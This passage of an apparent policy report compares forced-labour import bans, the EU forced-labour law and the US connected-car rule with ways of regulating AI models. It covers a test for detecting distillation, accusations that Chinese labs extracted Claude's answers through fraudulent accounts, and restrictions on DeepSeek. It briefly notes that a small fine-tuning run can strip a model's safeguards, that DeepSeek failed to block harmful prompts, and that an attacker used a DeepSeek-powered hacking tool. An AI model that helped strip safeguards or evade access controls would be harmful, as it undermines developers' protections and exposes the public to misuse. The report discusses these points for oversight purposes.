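score = log P(answer | later version) − log P(answer | earlier version)

P is the probability the model assigns to the teacher's answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. A teacher is the likely source if the later version of the model predicts that teacher's answers much better than the earlier version did, but predicts the other teachers' answers only a little better. The test correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidate teachers for all seven public models known to have learned from it.

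Deciding whether any distillation took place is harder. In controlled experiments, the test was right 83 percent of the time when its threshold had been set using other students of the same teachers. Accuracy fell to 61 percent for a teacher not used to set the threshold, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the true teacher was also removed from the list of candidates, the test wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher for 5 of 19 students.

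The test also depends on material that investigators may lack. When only DeepSeek-R1's final answers were available, and not its reasoning, the test identified none of the seven models correctly, and many American companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning. An investigator also needs an earlier version of the suspect model and the probabilities behind its answers. Every experiment with a known result involved only one main teacher, and distillation was the last stage of training, so it is unknown how quickly later training would hide the signs.

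### The dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending Claude over 16 million prompts through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had seen, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in China's state-run Global Times. On 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

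China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers basing products on Chinese open-weight models, though these are normally models whose weights the Chinese companies chose to publish.

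The American companies' best evidence is probably their own account records. These can show who sent prompts and how many they sent, but not whether the answers went into a particular model or how much they improved it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. The records may also miss part of the traffic, because a developer can buy other people's conversations with a model from a third party. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct collection.

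Tests of the finished models do not settle which sources they learned from either. Rawat and colleagues, who include an OpenAI employee, found signs that DeepSeek-R1 might have learned from OpenAI's o1 or from a Qwen model, but they call this analysis preliminary. They also found that they could identify which model had taught another after only 32 training examples. A positive result therefore can't show whether a developer copied a rival systematically or just happened to have a few of the rival's answers in its dataset.

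An AI development standard could avoid part of this dispute because it does not have to decide whether distillation is theft. The safety concern is that a student model can acquire dangerous knowledge from a teacher model's answers even if its developer filtered the rest of the training data. A rule could require developers to keep all their synthetic data, record which model wrote it, and filter it like any other training text. A developer who bought conversations might not know which model wrote them, but could still search them for hazardous material.

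### Which releases should require a filing

The EU's deforestation system ran into trouble when companies prepared to file a statement for every shipment, and AI models multiply faster than coffee shipments. Developers created about 1.15 million model pages on Hugging Face in 2025, or more than 3,100 a day, according to Erfan and colleagues. Many are small experiments or compressed copies. Requiring a full filing for each derivative would make the few that matter hard to find, and most of the people responsible could not supply the base model's training records.

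Filing only at the first release would be simple but would miss important changes. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is much better at hacking than its predecessor, although both are built on the same base model. A filing for every new version would catch such changes, but developers of hosted models can change them overnight, and many of their updates are trivial.

A better arrangement would be one full filing for each base model, with a reference number that later sellers can cite. A new version or derivative would need a supplement only if the further training was substantial or affected dangerous abilities or safeguards. The supplement would cover only the new data and tests. Copies that were only compressed would need just the reference number.

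The computing power used in training could help define "substantial". If the Lyon company's letters average 1,000 tokens and it trains on them three times, it uses 60 million tokens, or 0.0004 percent of the 15 trillion used to train the base model. The company would normally cite the reference number and describe what it had added. But a run that small can remove a model's safeguards, so computing power can't be the only criterion. A seller whose training weakened the safeguards should have to test the model again.

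The case is harder if the Chinese company has published its weights but sells nothing in Europe and has filed no records. The duty would then fall on the Lyon company, which has no way to obtain those records. A partial solution is to copy the carbon charge, which lets a foreign plant upload its figures once for all its European customers. A base-model developer could voluntarily do the same with its records, and European companies would have a reason to choose models whose developers had done so.

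## Import bans on goods made with forced labour

An American importer who can't show where the cotton in a shirt came from may be unable to import the shirt, whereas a company that can't get emissions records from a foreign steel mill can still bring the steel into the EU by paying the default charge. Under the earlier American rules, which lasted for most of a century, officials had to build a case against each foreign producer, and they rarely did.

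### Section 307 of the Tariff Act

Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930 bans imports made wholly or partly with forced labour, meaning work that people did not volunteer for and do under threat of a penalty. Congress passed it mainly to protect American workers from foreign competition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor* (2026). To keep coffee, tea and rubber available, Congress exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity. Importers could use this exemption more easily as manufacturing moved abroad, and between 2000 and 2015 customs officers stopped no goods under the law. Vandenberg (2021) told a Senate committee that Section 307 had been a "moribund statutory relic" until Congress removed the exemption.

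Even without the exception, officials had a lot to prove. Anybody can report suspected forced labour to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which then investigates. If the information "reasonably but not conclusively indicates" forced labour, CBP issues a withhold release order, and officers hold the goods it covers. The importer has three months to contest the hold on a shipment. If CBP reaches a firm conclusion, it can publish a formal finding and seize the goods. In January 2026 CBP was enforcing 55 orders and 8 findings worldwide.

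Until about 2018, an order typically covered one product from one producer. CBP therefore needed evidence about a particular workplace abroad and had to recognise that workplace's goods when they arrived, possibly as parts of other products. In 2020 it told congressional auditors that staff shortages had led it to drop some investigations.

The case-by-case method gives a producer a way to regain market access. *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) reports that CBP relaxed an order on palm oil in the first half of 2026 after deciding that the forced-labour problems had been fixed.

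### How the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act reversed the burden

Since June 2022, officials have presumed under the 2021 act that goods from Xinjiang are made with forced labour, so they do not have to investigate each factory. Congress had already applied the same presumption to goods made by North Korean workers anywhere in the world.

The Entity List extends the presumption to companies outside Xinjiang that take workers from the region under state transfer programmes or buy materials there. A task force of seven government agencies adds names by majority vote. The list began with 20 names and reached 190 on 29 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026).

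The government also names priority sectors. The first were cotton and clothing, tomatoes, and silica-based products such as polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar panels. It added aluminium, PVC plastic and seafood in 2024, and steel, copper, lithium, caustic soda and red dates in 2025, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Five More Priority Enforcement Sectors for Forced Labor Law* explains. The government uses the designation to show importers and officials where to look hardest, but does not presume that goods in these sectors are unlawful.

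Customs officers still have to identify goods linked to Xinjiang, because few shipments are marked as coming from there. According to Enos's *Strengthening Implementation of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, CBP had turned away more goods from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand than from China by May 2024. The act reverses the burden of proof only after an officer has some reason to suspect a link, such as Xinjiang cotton in a shirt sewn in Vietnam.

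Under its June 2026 guidance, CBP excludes goods it has linked to Xinjiang or a listed company, and the importer has 180 days to protest. If CBP only suspects a link, it can detain the goods, and the importer has 30 days to respond.

| | Applicability review | Exception review |
|---|---|---|
| The importer's argument | The goods have no link to Xinjiang or a listed company | The goods have a link, but nobody used forced labour |
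| What the importer must document | The origin of every input | The treatment of workers at every linked supplier |
| Standard of proof | Enough to satisfy CBP that the law does not apply | "Clear and convincing" evidence |

McAllister and colleagues warn that a gap in one supplier's records can cause an exception request to fail. Importers with traceable goods have good reason to choose the first route.

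### A shipment of solar panels

In July 2024 CBP began excluding solar panels made by Maxeon, a Singapore company with factories in the Mexican cities of Ensenada and Mexicali. Xinjiang had about 41 percent of the world's capacity for making solar-grade polysilicon in 2021, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, so a panel assembled almost anywhere could contain polysilicon from there.

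US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has five days after goods arrive to decide whether to block them, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Customs gets tougher on forced labor*. An importer of solar panels who receives a detention notice then has to trace how the panels were made. Miners dig up quartzite, a smelter turns it into crude silicon, and a chemical plant purifies that into polysilicon. Other factories melt the polysilicon into ingots, slice the ingots into wafers, make the wafers into cells and assemble the cells into panels. CBP's sample file for a solar importer has documents from all seven stages, according to Thompson Hine's *CBP Releases New UFLPA Guidance on Applicability Review Submissions* (2023).

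At each stage, CBP wants evidence that a sale was agreed and carried out. The contract and invoice show who agreed to buy what, the proof of payment shows that the buyer paid, and the freight documents show that the material was shipped. Production records connect the material entering a factory with the goods leaving it. If a wafer maker bought 100 tonnes of polysilicon from an approved plant but sold wafers that needed 120, the importer has to explain the other 20. Sworn statements are unlikely to be enough, and CBP is also unlikely to accept untranslated or redacted records.

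Energy Jobline's *Domestic solar panel manufacturing hopeful Maxeon shut out of market* (2025) reports that Maxeon submitted thousands of pages of documents. When US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) kept its solar panels out, the company filed protests. CBP's electronics centre passed the protests to the agency's legal office, which discussed them with Maxeon for several months, declined to issue a public ruling and sent them back. The electronics centre then rejected them in March 2025, according to Solar Builder's *Maxeon to contest U.S. Customs’ decision to continue to detain its modules*. Maxeon said it was told only in general terms that its documents were insufficient. The company could try again with new shipments, since CBP judges each one separately, but the same documents would probably fail.

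Maxeon sued in the US Court of International Trade in July 2025. Its revenue for the first half of that year was $39 million, down from $372 million a year earlier, according to Maxeon Solar Technologies' *Form 6-K* (2025). Maxeon had also sold most of its business outside the United States and its largest customer had gone bankrupt, so the detentions did not cause all of the fall. The case was still open in April 2026, when pv magazine reported that Maxeon, facing claims of more than $70 million, had applied for court-supervised management in Singapore. Without a reasoned public decision, outsiders can't tell whether CBP found a real gap in the records or wrongly shut out a lawful producer.

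CBP detained solar cells from the Korean company Qcells in August 2025, and the shortage led Qcells to furlough 1,000 workers at its factories in Georgia. CBP eventually accepted that the cells complied with the law. The factories returned to normal only in March 2026, according to PV Tech's *VSUN solar modules detained under UFLPA*.

US Customs and Border Protection processes goods faster when it has already cleared their supply chain. In 2023 it said that importers who showed this waited 10 to 14 days on average. An importer who changes one supplier may lose that advantage.

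### Shipments stopped, denied and released

Official figures for detained shipments need care because U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) changed its counting method in 2026. CBP's *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update* explains that the agency now counts each import transaction as a shipment. CSIS reported 16,755 detained shipments, worth nearly $3.7 billion, by August 2025. The Congressional Research Service reported about 42,000 by March 2026, but their value had risen only to $3.9 billion. Most of the increase in shipments therefore comes from the new method.

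Before the change, DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025) counted more than 17,000 inspected shipments, of which CBP had denied over 10,000. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) gives separate figures for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

| Period | Shipments stopped | Value | Result | Counting method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to May 2024 | About 7,000 | Over $3 billion | Fewer than half denied | Old | Enos |
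| October 2024 to September 2025 | About 7,325 | – | About 6.5% released | Old | Troutman Pepper Locke |
| June 2022 to December 2025 | Over 17,000 | – | Over 10,000 denied | Old | DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi |
| October 2024 to April 2026 | 17,651 | $295 million | 10,959 denied | New | McAllister and colleagues |
| June 2022 to March 2026 | About 42,000 | $3.9 billion | – | New | Congressional Research Service |

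Mirza (2026), in *The Impacts Of Forced Labor Prevention On U.S. Trade Policy*, puts the average release rate for detained goods at about 50 percent before 2025 and about 35 percent once that year is included. Mirza is unsure whether CBP has raised its standards. Another possible explanation is that the shipments have become smaller. Those stopped since October 2024 were worth about $17,000 each on average, compared with roughly $150,000 for earlier ones under the same counting method. Few importers would assemble thousands of pages of documents to recover $17,000 of goods, so the lower release rate may partly reflect importers who gave up.

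CBP's public dashboard combines exceptions with releases of goods that were outside the law from the start, so it does not show how many importers, if any, have won an exception by meeting the "clear and convincing" standard. Members of Congress complained about this in 2023. They said the act required CBP to report to Congress when it released cargo it had stopped, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Forced Labor Enforcement Sought by Lawmakers*. CBP apparently thought it did not need to report applicability reviews, which determine whether the law covers the goods, Just Style noted.

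### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

CBP stopped a record number of shipments in fiscal year 2025, but enforcement fell sharply during the year. From April to August 2025, it stopped less than a quarter as many shipments as in the preceding five months, according to the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *Congressional Inquiry Concerning UFLPA Enforcement* (2026). In July it stopped only 14.

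The value of goods CBP stopped fell even further, from about $1.58 billion in 2023 to $1.40 billion in 2024 and $183 million in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in JD Supra's *UFLPA Enforcement*. Some of this decline would be due to importers moving their purchases away from Xinjiang, leaving less to stop. But supply chains don't change fast enough to explain a month with 14 detentions. CSIS mentions speculation that the government was waiting to settle its tariffs first.

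McAllister and colleagues describe enforcement in fiscal year 2026 as generally in line with 2025. That is compatible with the critics' complaint, because enforcement was already low by value in 2025. In September 2026, members of Congress from both parties asked for a briefing on reports of far fewer detentions in high-risk sectors. In their letter, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), they welcomed the July additions to the Entity List, the first since January 2025, and said that hundreds more cases were awaiting approval.

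CBP has meanwhile used the older law more often, issuing four withhold release orders in the first half of 2026, compared with five in all of 2025 and two in 2024. The latest covered Serbian copper and clothing made in Jordan, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026).

### Testing where cotton grew

Documents can be false, so CBP also runs laboratories in Savannah, Los Angeles and New York that test goods for physical signs of origin. They mainly compare isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with slightly different masses. The proportion of heavy oxygen and hydrogen in rain varies with climate, altitude and distance from the sea. Cotton plants build local water into their fibres, so the isotopes in the fibres are evidence of where the cotton grew.

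The laboratory measures the ratio of heavy to light atoms in a sample and compares it with a fixed standard:

δ = (R_sample / R_standard − 1) × 1,000

R is the ratio of heavy to light atoms. The analyst usually tests several elements and compares the results with those for samples from known farms. The method also works for some foods. CSIS reports that the BBC used it to find Chinese tomatoes in tomato paste labelled as Italian in British and EU shops.

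Blending weakens the test because the result for a mixture is roughly the average of its ingredients. Suppose Xinjiang cotton differs from American cotton by 4 units on this scale. A shirt made of 10 percent Xinjiang cotton and 90 percent American cotton would differ from an all-American one by only 0.4 units. If American farms vary among themselves by a full unit, the test couldn't distinguish that shirt. A blend from two other countries might also happen to resemble Xinjiang cotton. Measuring more elements reduces both problems, but the laboratory still needs good reference samples, and investigators can't freely collect new ones in Xinjiang.

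DNA testing can distinguish some species of cotton, which helps to expose ordinary cotton sold as an expensive long-fibre kind. But farmers in many countries grow the same species, so natural DNA is little help in working out where a plant grew, and bleaching and dyeing damage it. Some suppliers spray synthetic DNA onto raw cotton as a tag, and a laboratory later looks for the tag in the cloth. Finding it shows that tagged cotton is present, but the spinning mill may have mixed in other fibre. Proofs about AI training data have a similar gap, because they can show that a developer used certain data without ruling out that it also used other data.

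Neither test can identify the company that processed the cotton. Reuters' *How firms linked to sanctioned Chinese cotton giant sell clothes* (2026) describes three Vietnamese garment makers that continued to buy much of their cotton from Esquel, a Hong Kong textile group on the Entity List since November 2024. All three once used the Esquel name, and they had exported at least $5 million of cotton goods to the United States since the listing. Esquel denies any link to forced labour, and Reuters could not establish whether those goods contained its cotton. Experts told Reuters that mills routinely blend cotton from different sources. If Esquel had spun American cotton into yarn, an isotope test would correctly show an American origin but would not reveal Esquel's involvement.

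CBP has also detained very little clothing relative to imports. According to U.S. Congress (2024), it detained $43 million of textiles, clothing and footwear between June 2022 and September 2023, while the country imported $184 billion of them in 2022 alone. The detained goods were worth about 0.02% of that year's imports.

### Why the law does not depend on audits

In an ordinary factory, an auditor checks the payroll and interviews workers in private. In Xinjiang, workers face coercion from the state as well as their employer. Enos cites evidence that the authorities send people who refuse a labour transfer to political re-education camps, and a worker who tells an auditor the truth may take the same risk. Free and forced workers therefore have reason to give the same answer, so the auditor cannot distinguish them by interviewing them. Payroll records cannot show that the work is voluntary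 either, since an employer can pay people who had no choice about coming.

Anti-Slavery International's *What is the impact of the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* (2023) argues that due diligence in the region is impossible because of surveillance and intimidation. The lawmakers' letter of September 2026 cites the lack of trustworthy audits as a justification for the presumption.

The act avoids this problem by restricting products based on where they came from instead of how their makers were treated. Banks, shipping companies and factories in other countries hold much of the evidence about origin outside Xinjiang, and officials can compare their records. Steptoe's *Human Rights Due Diligence vs Documentary Compliance* describes how heavily CBP's guidance relies on these records. But a company can fully document its cotton and still know little about the people who sewed the shirt.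 Origin records also don't show when workers have been transferred to factories elsewhere in China, which is why the Entity List matters.

An importer could in theory win an exception for goods from an honest employer in Xinjiang, but it would need convincing evidence about the workforce, and credible audits are lacking there. In practice, the presumption of forced labour comes close to a ban on goods from the region.

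### The EU Forced Labour Regulation

The EU's ban, Regulation 2024/3015, applies from 14 December 2027. It covers every product sold in the EU or exported from it, including goods made in Europe, but leaves the burden of proof with the authorities. The European Parliament had wanted to reverse the burden for high-risk regions, but the final law did not include that change.

The European Commission leads the investigation when the suspected forced labour is outside the EU, and national authorities lead when it is on their own territory. The lead authority first asks the company what it has done to find and prevent forced labour in its supply chain. The company has 30 working days to answer. If the authority still has a substantiated concern, it opens a formal investigation and aims to decide within nine months. The company can keep selling the goods in the meantime, whereas US customs holds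 an importer's goods at the port.

If the authority establishes that forced labour was used, it bans the product and orders the company to withdraw and dispose of existing stock. Once the company has removed the forced labour from its supply chain, it can ask the authority to lift the ban. Customs officers enforce these decisions at the border but do not have to work out how each product was made.

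The regulation also requires the Commission to provide a public database of products and places with a high risk of forced labour, including forced labour imposed by a state. The database helps authorities choose what to investigate and helps companies see which suppliers to check. Unlike the American Entity List, the database does not make any product unlawful.

The regulation will be hardest to enforce in Xinjiang. European inspectors can visit a foreign factory only if the company agrees and the host government does not object. The regulation partly compensates by letting an authority decide a case on other available facts when a company or government refuses to cooperate. How much this helps will depend on what evidence the Commission accepts as sufficient, since general evidence about a region may not prove that a particular factory used forced labour.

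### Who should have to prove it

The best argument for a presumption is that importers can get evidence that officials can't, because suppliers want to keep their customers. Anti-Slavery International observed that importers whose goods were detained had started to disclose supply chains that companies had long called too difficult to trace. Section 307 also shows that little happens when a small staff must prove each case.

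A presumption, however, also penalises lawful producers for other people's offences. Enos reports that researchers at Sheffield Hallam University identified 55,000 companies in Xinjiang and found at least 150 hiring Uyghurs through state transfer programmes. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could count only what they could document. But the presumption covers all 55,000, including any family workshop that has never taken a transferred worker. The Congressional Research Service notes that some industry groups warn broad bans can leave vulnerable workers poorer.

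Importers outside the region can suffer too. The battery importer Camel Energy is not on the Entity List, though its parent company is. According to Crowell & Moring's *CBP Faces Legal Challenge Over Exclusion of Camel Energy's Battery Imports* (2025), the company complained in court that CBP had excluded two shipments "on suspicion" without producing evidence, and that its protests failed automatically after months without a decision. These are the company's allegations, but they point to a real weakness in making importers prove their innocence, which is that the agency can keep goods out by not making a decision.

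A presumption also makes it easier to apply a law beyond its purpose. The Entity List entry for the genetics company BGI rests partly on a finding that it helps Xinjiang's authorities run mass surveillance. That finding does not show that forced workers built BGI's sequencing machines, though it may be a good reason to shun the company.

Leaving the burden of proof with the authorities protects against such mistakes. The accused company learns the case against it, and a producer that improves its working conditions can regain access to the market. But this approach also means that many guilty producers will never face an investigation.

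Suppose officials suspect 1,000 shipments, of which 100 contain forced-labour goods. If every importer has to prove its case and one lawful importer in five can't, the law blocks 180 lawful shipments along with nearly all the unlawful ones. If officials have to prove each case and have the staff for 40 investigations, they may block hardly any lawful goods but will let at least 60 unlawful shipments through. Clear instructions and quick decisions for importers would reduce the number of lawful shipments blocked, and hiring investigators would reduce the number of unlawful ones let through. But more investigators would achieve little where a government can keep them out and punish witnesses, so the case for presuming forced labour is much stronger in Xinjiang than in a country with free trade unions and working courts.

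## Restricting AI models by origin or developer

The American forced-labour law depends on customs officers being able to hold a container until the importer produces documents. A government could apply the same presumption to AI models from a listed developer or country, but it would first need another way to keep them off the market.

### Where a government could stop a model

If customers use a model on the developer's own servers, the developer is the obvious party to regulate. The authority can forbid it to accept local customers, and can fine it if it has an office or money in the country. If it has neither, the authority has to order internet providers to block the service and banks to stop payments. An individual can get round such a block in minutes with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. A hospital or bank would find that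 harder, because it needs a contract, invoices and a supplier it can sue. Determined companies may still get access. For example, Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but says Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to reach it.

The duty could also fall on cloud companies. Many offer models that customers can use without installing anything, and they could remove a listed model within a day. But they also rent out bare machines, onto which customers can load any model. The cloud company often can't see what is running on these machines, so it would be unreasonable to hold it responsible for everything its customers upload.

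Apple and Google run the stores that supply most phone apps outside China, so an authority has only two companies to deal with. A 2024 American law aimed at the video app TikTok exposed app stores and hosting companies to fines of up to $5,000 per user. Removing an app stops new downloads but has less effect on existing users. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended downloads in South Korea while it dealt with the privacy regulator's concerns. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open to everyone.

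A robot or car with a model inside passes through customs, so the importer can be responsible for compliance, as usual. The US Federal Communications Commission has barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*). But customs officers can't see which model a robot contains, and the maker can replace it over the internet after the sale. A rule on devices would therefore have to cover software updates as well as imports.

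An authority could also regulate businesses that build models into their own products, by requiring a record of every model they use. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, developer of the coding tool Cursor, have used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Their customers may not know this. Slashdot noted that Cursor's Composer 2 model was built on Moonshot's Kimi, so a company that bought Cursor could be using a descendant of a Chinese model without having chosen one. Suppliers would therefore have to disclose what their models are built on. A supplier that failed to disclose this might go undetected until an employee reported it or a lineage test pointed to the parent model.

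### Open-weight models

The site that distributes an open-weight model could delete its page within minutes of an order, but anyone who has the file can post it elsewhere under another name. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to longform.social's account of the paper *Two Loops*. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take one reviewer about ten years.

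The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee compared these copies, which nobody can withdraw, with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms manufacturers. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. The committees argue that derivatives of an AI model are far harder to trace than the equipment, and that replacing them can take months.

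A ban on using an open-weight model would also do little to stop criminals. The committees cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Forbidding Korean companies to use DeepSeek would not have prevented that attack.

Such a ban would mainly affect law-abiding companies. The pressure on the developer would depend on how it earns money. A developer that charges nothing for its weights or their use would lose little if foreign users stopped using them. But the committees report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and developers with such licences would lose fees under a ban. The pressure could also fade if the developer's own government restricted exports of its models. Chan reported that in October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting exports of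 certain advanced AI models.

### The US connected-vehicle rule

The United States already has a detailed rule on the origin of software in cars. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 under an executive order and a law giving the president emergency economic powers. Modern cars contain modems, cameras and microphones, and their makers can update them remotely. Covington's *Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025) explains that the rule aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting data from cars or manipulating them remotely.

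The rule covers connectivity systems, which link a car to outside networks, and automated driving systems. The test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) is whether the person who designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the system is owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of China or Russia. A supplier in Shenzhen therefore fails the test even if the Chinese state owns none of it.

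| What the rule bans | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling connected cars that contain Chinese or Russian connectivity or automated driving software | Model year 2027 |
| Sales of connected cars by makers with sufficient ties to China or Russia, even if they build the cars in the United States | Model year 2027 |
| Importing Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or January 2029 for parts without a model year |

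Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control cannot avoid the ban by buying all their software and hardware elsewhere, as Hogan Lovells' *US BIS final rule prohibits imports, sales of connected vehicles* explains. They also cannot run robotaxi services. The rule applies only to passenger vehicles, though the department planned another rule for commercial vehicles, according to JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*.

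Carmakers and hardware importers must file a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year, renew it annually and update it when necessary, according to FBT Gibbons' *New Restrictions on Vehicle Connectivity Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. The draft rule would have required them to submit bills of materials listing hardware and software components. The final rule instead requires them to certify that they have investigated their suppliers, and to keep the supporting records in case the department asks for them. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns* notes that the changes reduced the work in some cases, but that companies still have to examine their supply chains closely.

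Carmakers can make these declarations because contracts and company records usually show who supplied a piece of software and who owns the supplier. They do not have to prove how carefully the supplier wrote or tested it. A comparable declaration for AI could name the developer of each base model fairly easily, but it would not show whether that developer had filtered its data or protected its weights.

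The rule also makes two exceptions that would matter for AI. Software made before 17 March 2026 remains lawful if no Chinese or Russian company has altered it since. Most open-source software is exempt, provided anyone can read, change and redistribute its complete source code. An open-weight model would not clearly qualify, because developers often publish the weights without the code and data used to make them.

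The software ban has affected American brands as well as Chinese ones. By June 2026, Ford was seeking authorisation to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus, and other carmakers were doing the same for models that had been sold in America for years, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). *This Government Rule Is The Reason Several Foreign-Made EVs Are Banned* (Bea, 2026) explains that the Nautilus has software installed in China.

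Congress wants to go further. By July, proposed legislation included ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). In early December, lawmakers from both parties agreed on a bill to ban the import, production, sale and resale of vehicles and connected technology tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The bans would begin in stages from January 2027 (Vimal, 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*).

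### Restrictions on DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Governments began restricting DeepSeek soon after its app became popular in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data that month. American states mainly restricted use by their own employees and on their own equipment. Virginia's *Executive Order 46* (2025) barred DeepSeek's apps from state devices and networks and gave employees until 12 February, the day after the order, to delete them. Texas and New York also imposed restrictions, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bans covering other Chinese models too, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

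Virginia banned the use of DeepSeek over concerns that China's government could access user data and that the product's security was weak, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. The order also cited studies finding that DeepSeek failed to block harmful prompts. This failure concerns the finished product's behavior, so a regulator could test for it without knowing how the model was trained.

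The broadest American measure so far is a Department of Homeland Security order dated 24 July 2026 and published in October. It requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, along with other companies' products built on DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) lists the stated risks:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have extensive legal powers to access private companies' infrastructure.
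- The service collects personal information and may track its users.
- The models may contain malware or other security weaknesses, and researchers found critical flaws in the iPhone app.

The first two risks come mainly from using DeepSeek's own service. If an American company runs the downloaded weights on its own servers, prompts need not go to China. The main reason for restriction that would still apply to such a copy is possible malware or hidden weaknesses. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

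The department did not base the order on how DeepSeek tested its models or guarded their weights, and it did not cite the September advisory on distillation. An agency can request an exception within 60 days if it has a compelling justification, such as an important function it could not otherwise perform. Exceptions therefore depend largely on the agency's need for the product, and DeepSeek cannot obtain one by improving its development practices.

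The order does not cover private use, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that third-party products will be hard to track. The order may still influence private companies. Experts expect software firms and cloud providers to reconsider Chinese models, according to The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026). A supplier that sells to both government and private customers may find it simplest to use one approved model for everyone.

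Under the same procurement system, federal contractors already may not supply or use excluded products in performing a contract covered by an exclusion order, and they must check a government website for new orders, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. The National Law Review warns that the meaning of "use" is unclear. A contractor might not know, for example, whether the rule covers an engineer who asks an excluded model for help with a spreadsheet.

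Several bills would go beyond these orders. SecurityWeek reported that a bipartisan proposal from 2025 would bar Chinese AI from federal agencies, except for research and counterterrorism. A Senate bill focuses on DeepSeek and any successor from its parent company, High Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. That definition is clear, but it could exclude an unrelated company's product built on DeepSeek's weights.

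Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, does concern development. It would penalise foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. But the bill is meant to protect American developers from copying, so a company could comply and still release an untested model.

American officials have also considered using the Commerce Department's Entity List, which is separate from the forced-labour list of the same name and mainly restricts what American companies may export to listed companies. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes such a listing as a way to block American access to Chinese labs' technology. But the House committees note that the Chinese developer Zhipu is already on the list, and its newest weights are still available to anyone. Stan (2026)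 reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June an official panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

### What a presumption would require

A ban based on Chinese jurisdiction would exclude a Shanghai developer that tests its models early, filters its data, secures its weights and reports every incident, but admit a Toronto developer that does none of this. That may be acceptable in a security rule, since good testing does not protect a company from demands by its government. But the ban gives neither developer a reason to develop its models more safely.

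A presumption about how a model was developed would need to rest on a list of companies chosen for their development practices. Listed companies would also need to know what evidence could rebut the presumption and how to get off the list.

| Ground for listing | Evidence that could rebut it | Route off the list |
|---|---|---|
| The developer filed no records | Fingerprints lodged during training, dated test results and access logs | Complete records for a new model |
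| The developer filed false records | A successful re-run of random stretches of training | Repeated outside audits |
| The developer concealed a theft or other serious incident | Independently held security logs and private staff interviews | A tested reporting system |
| The developer's government blocks outside checks | A completed audit with free access to staff and records | A change in the government's law or practice |

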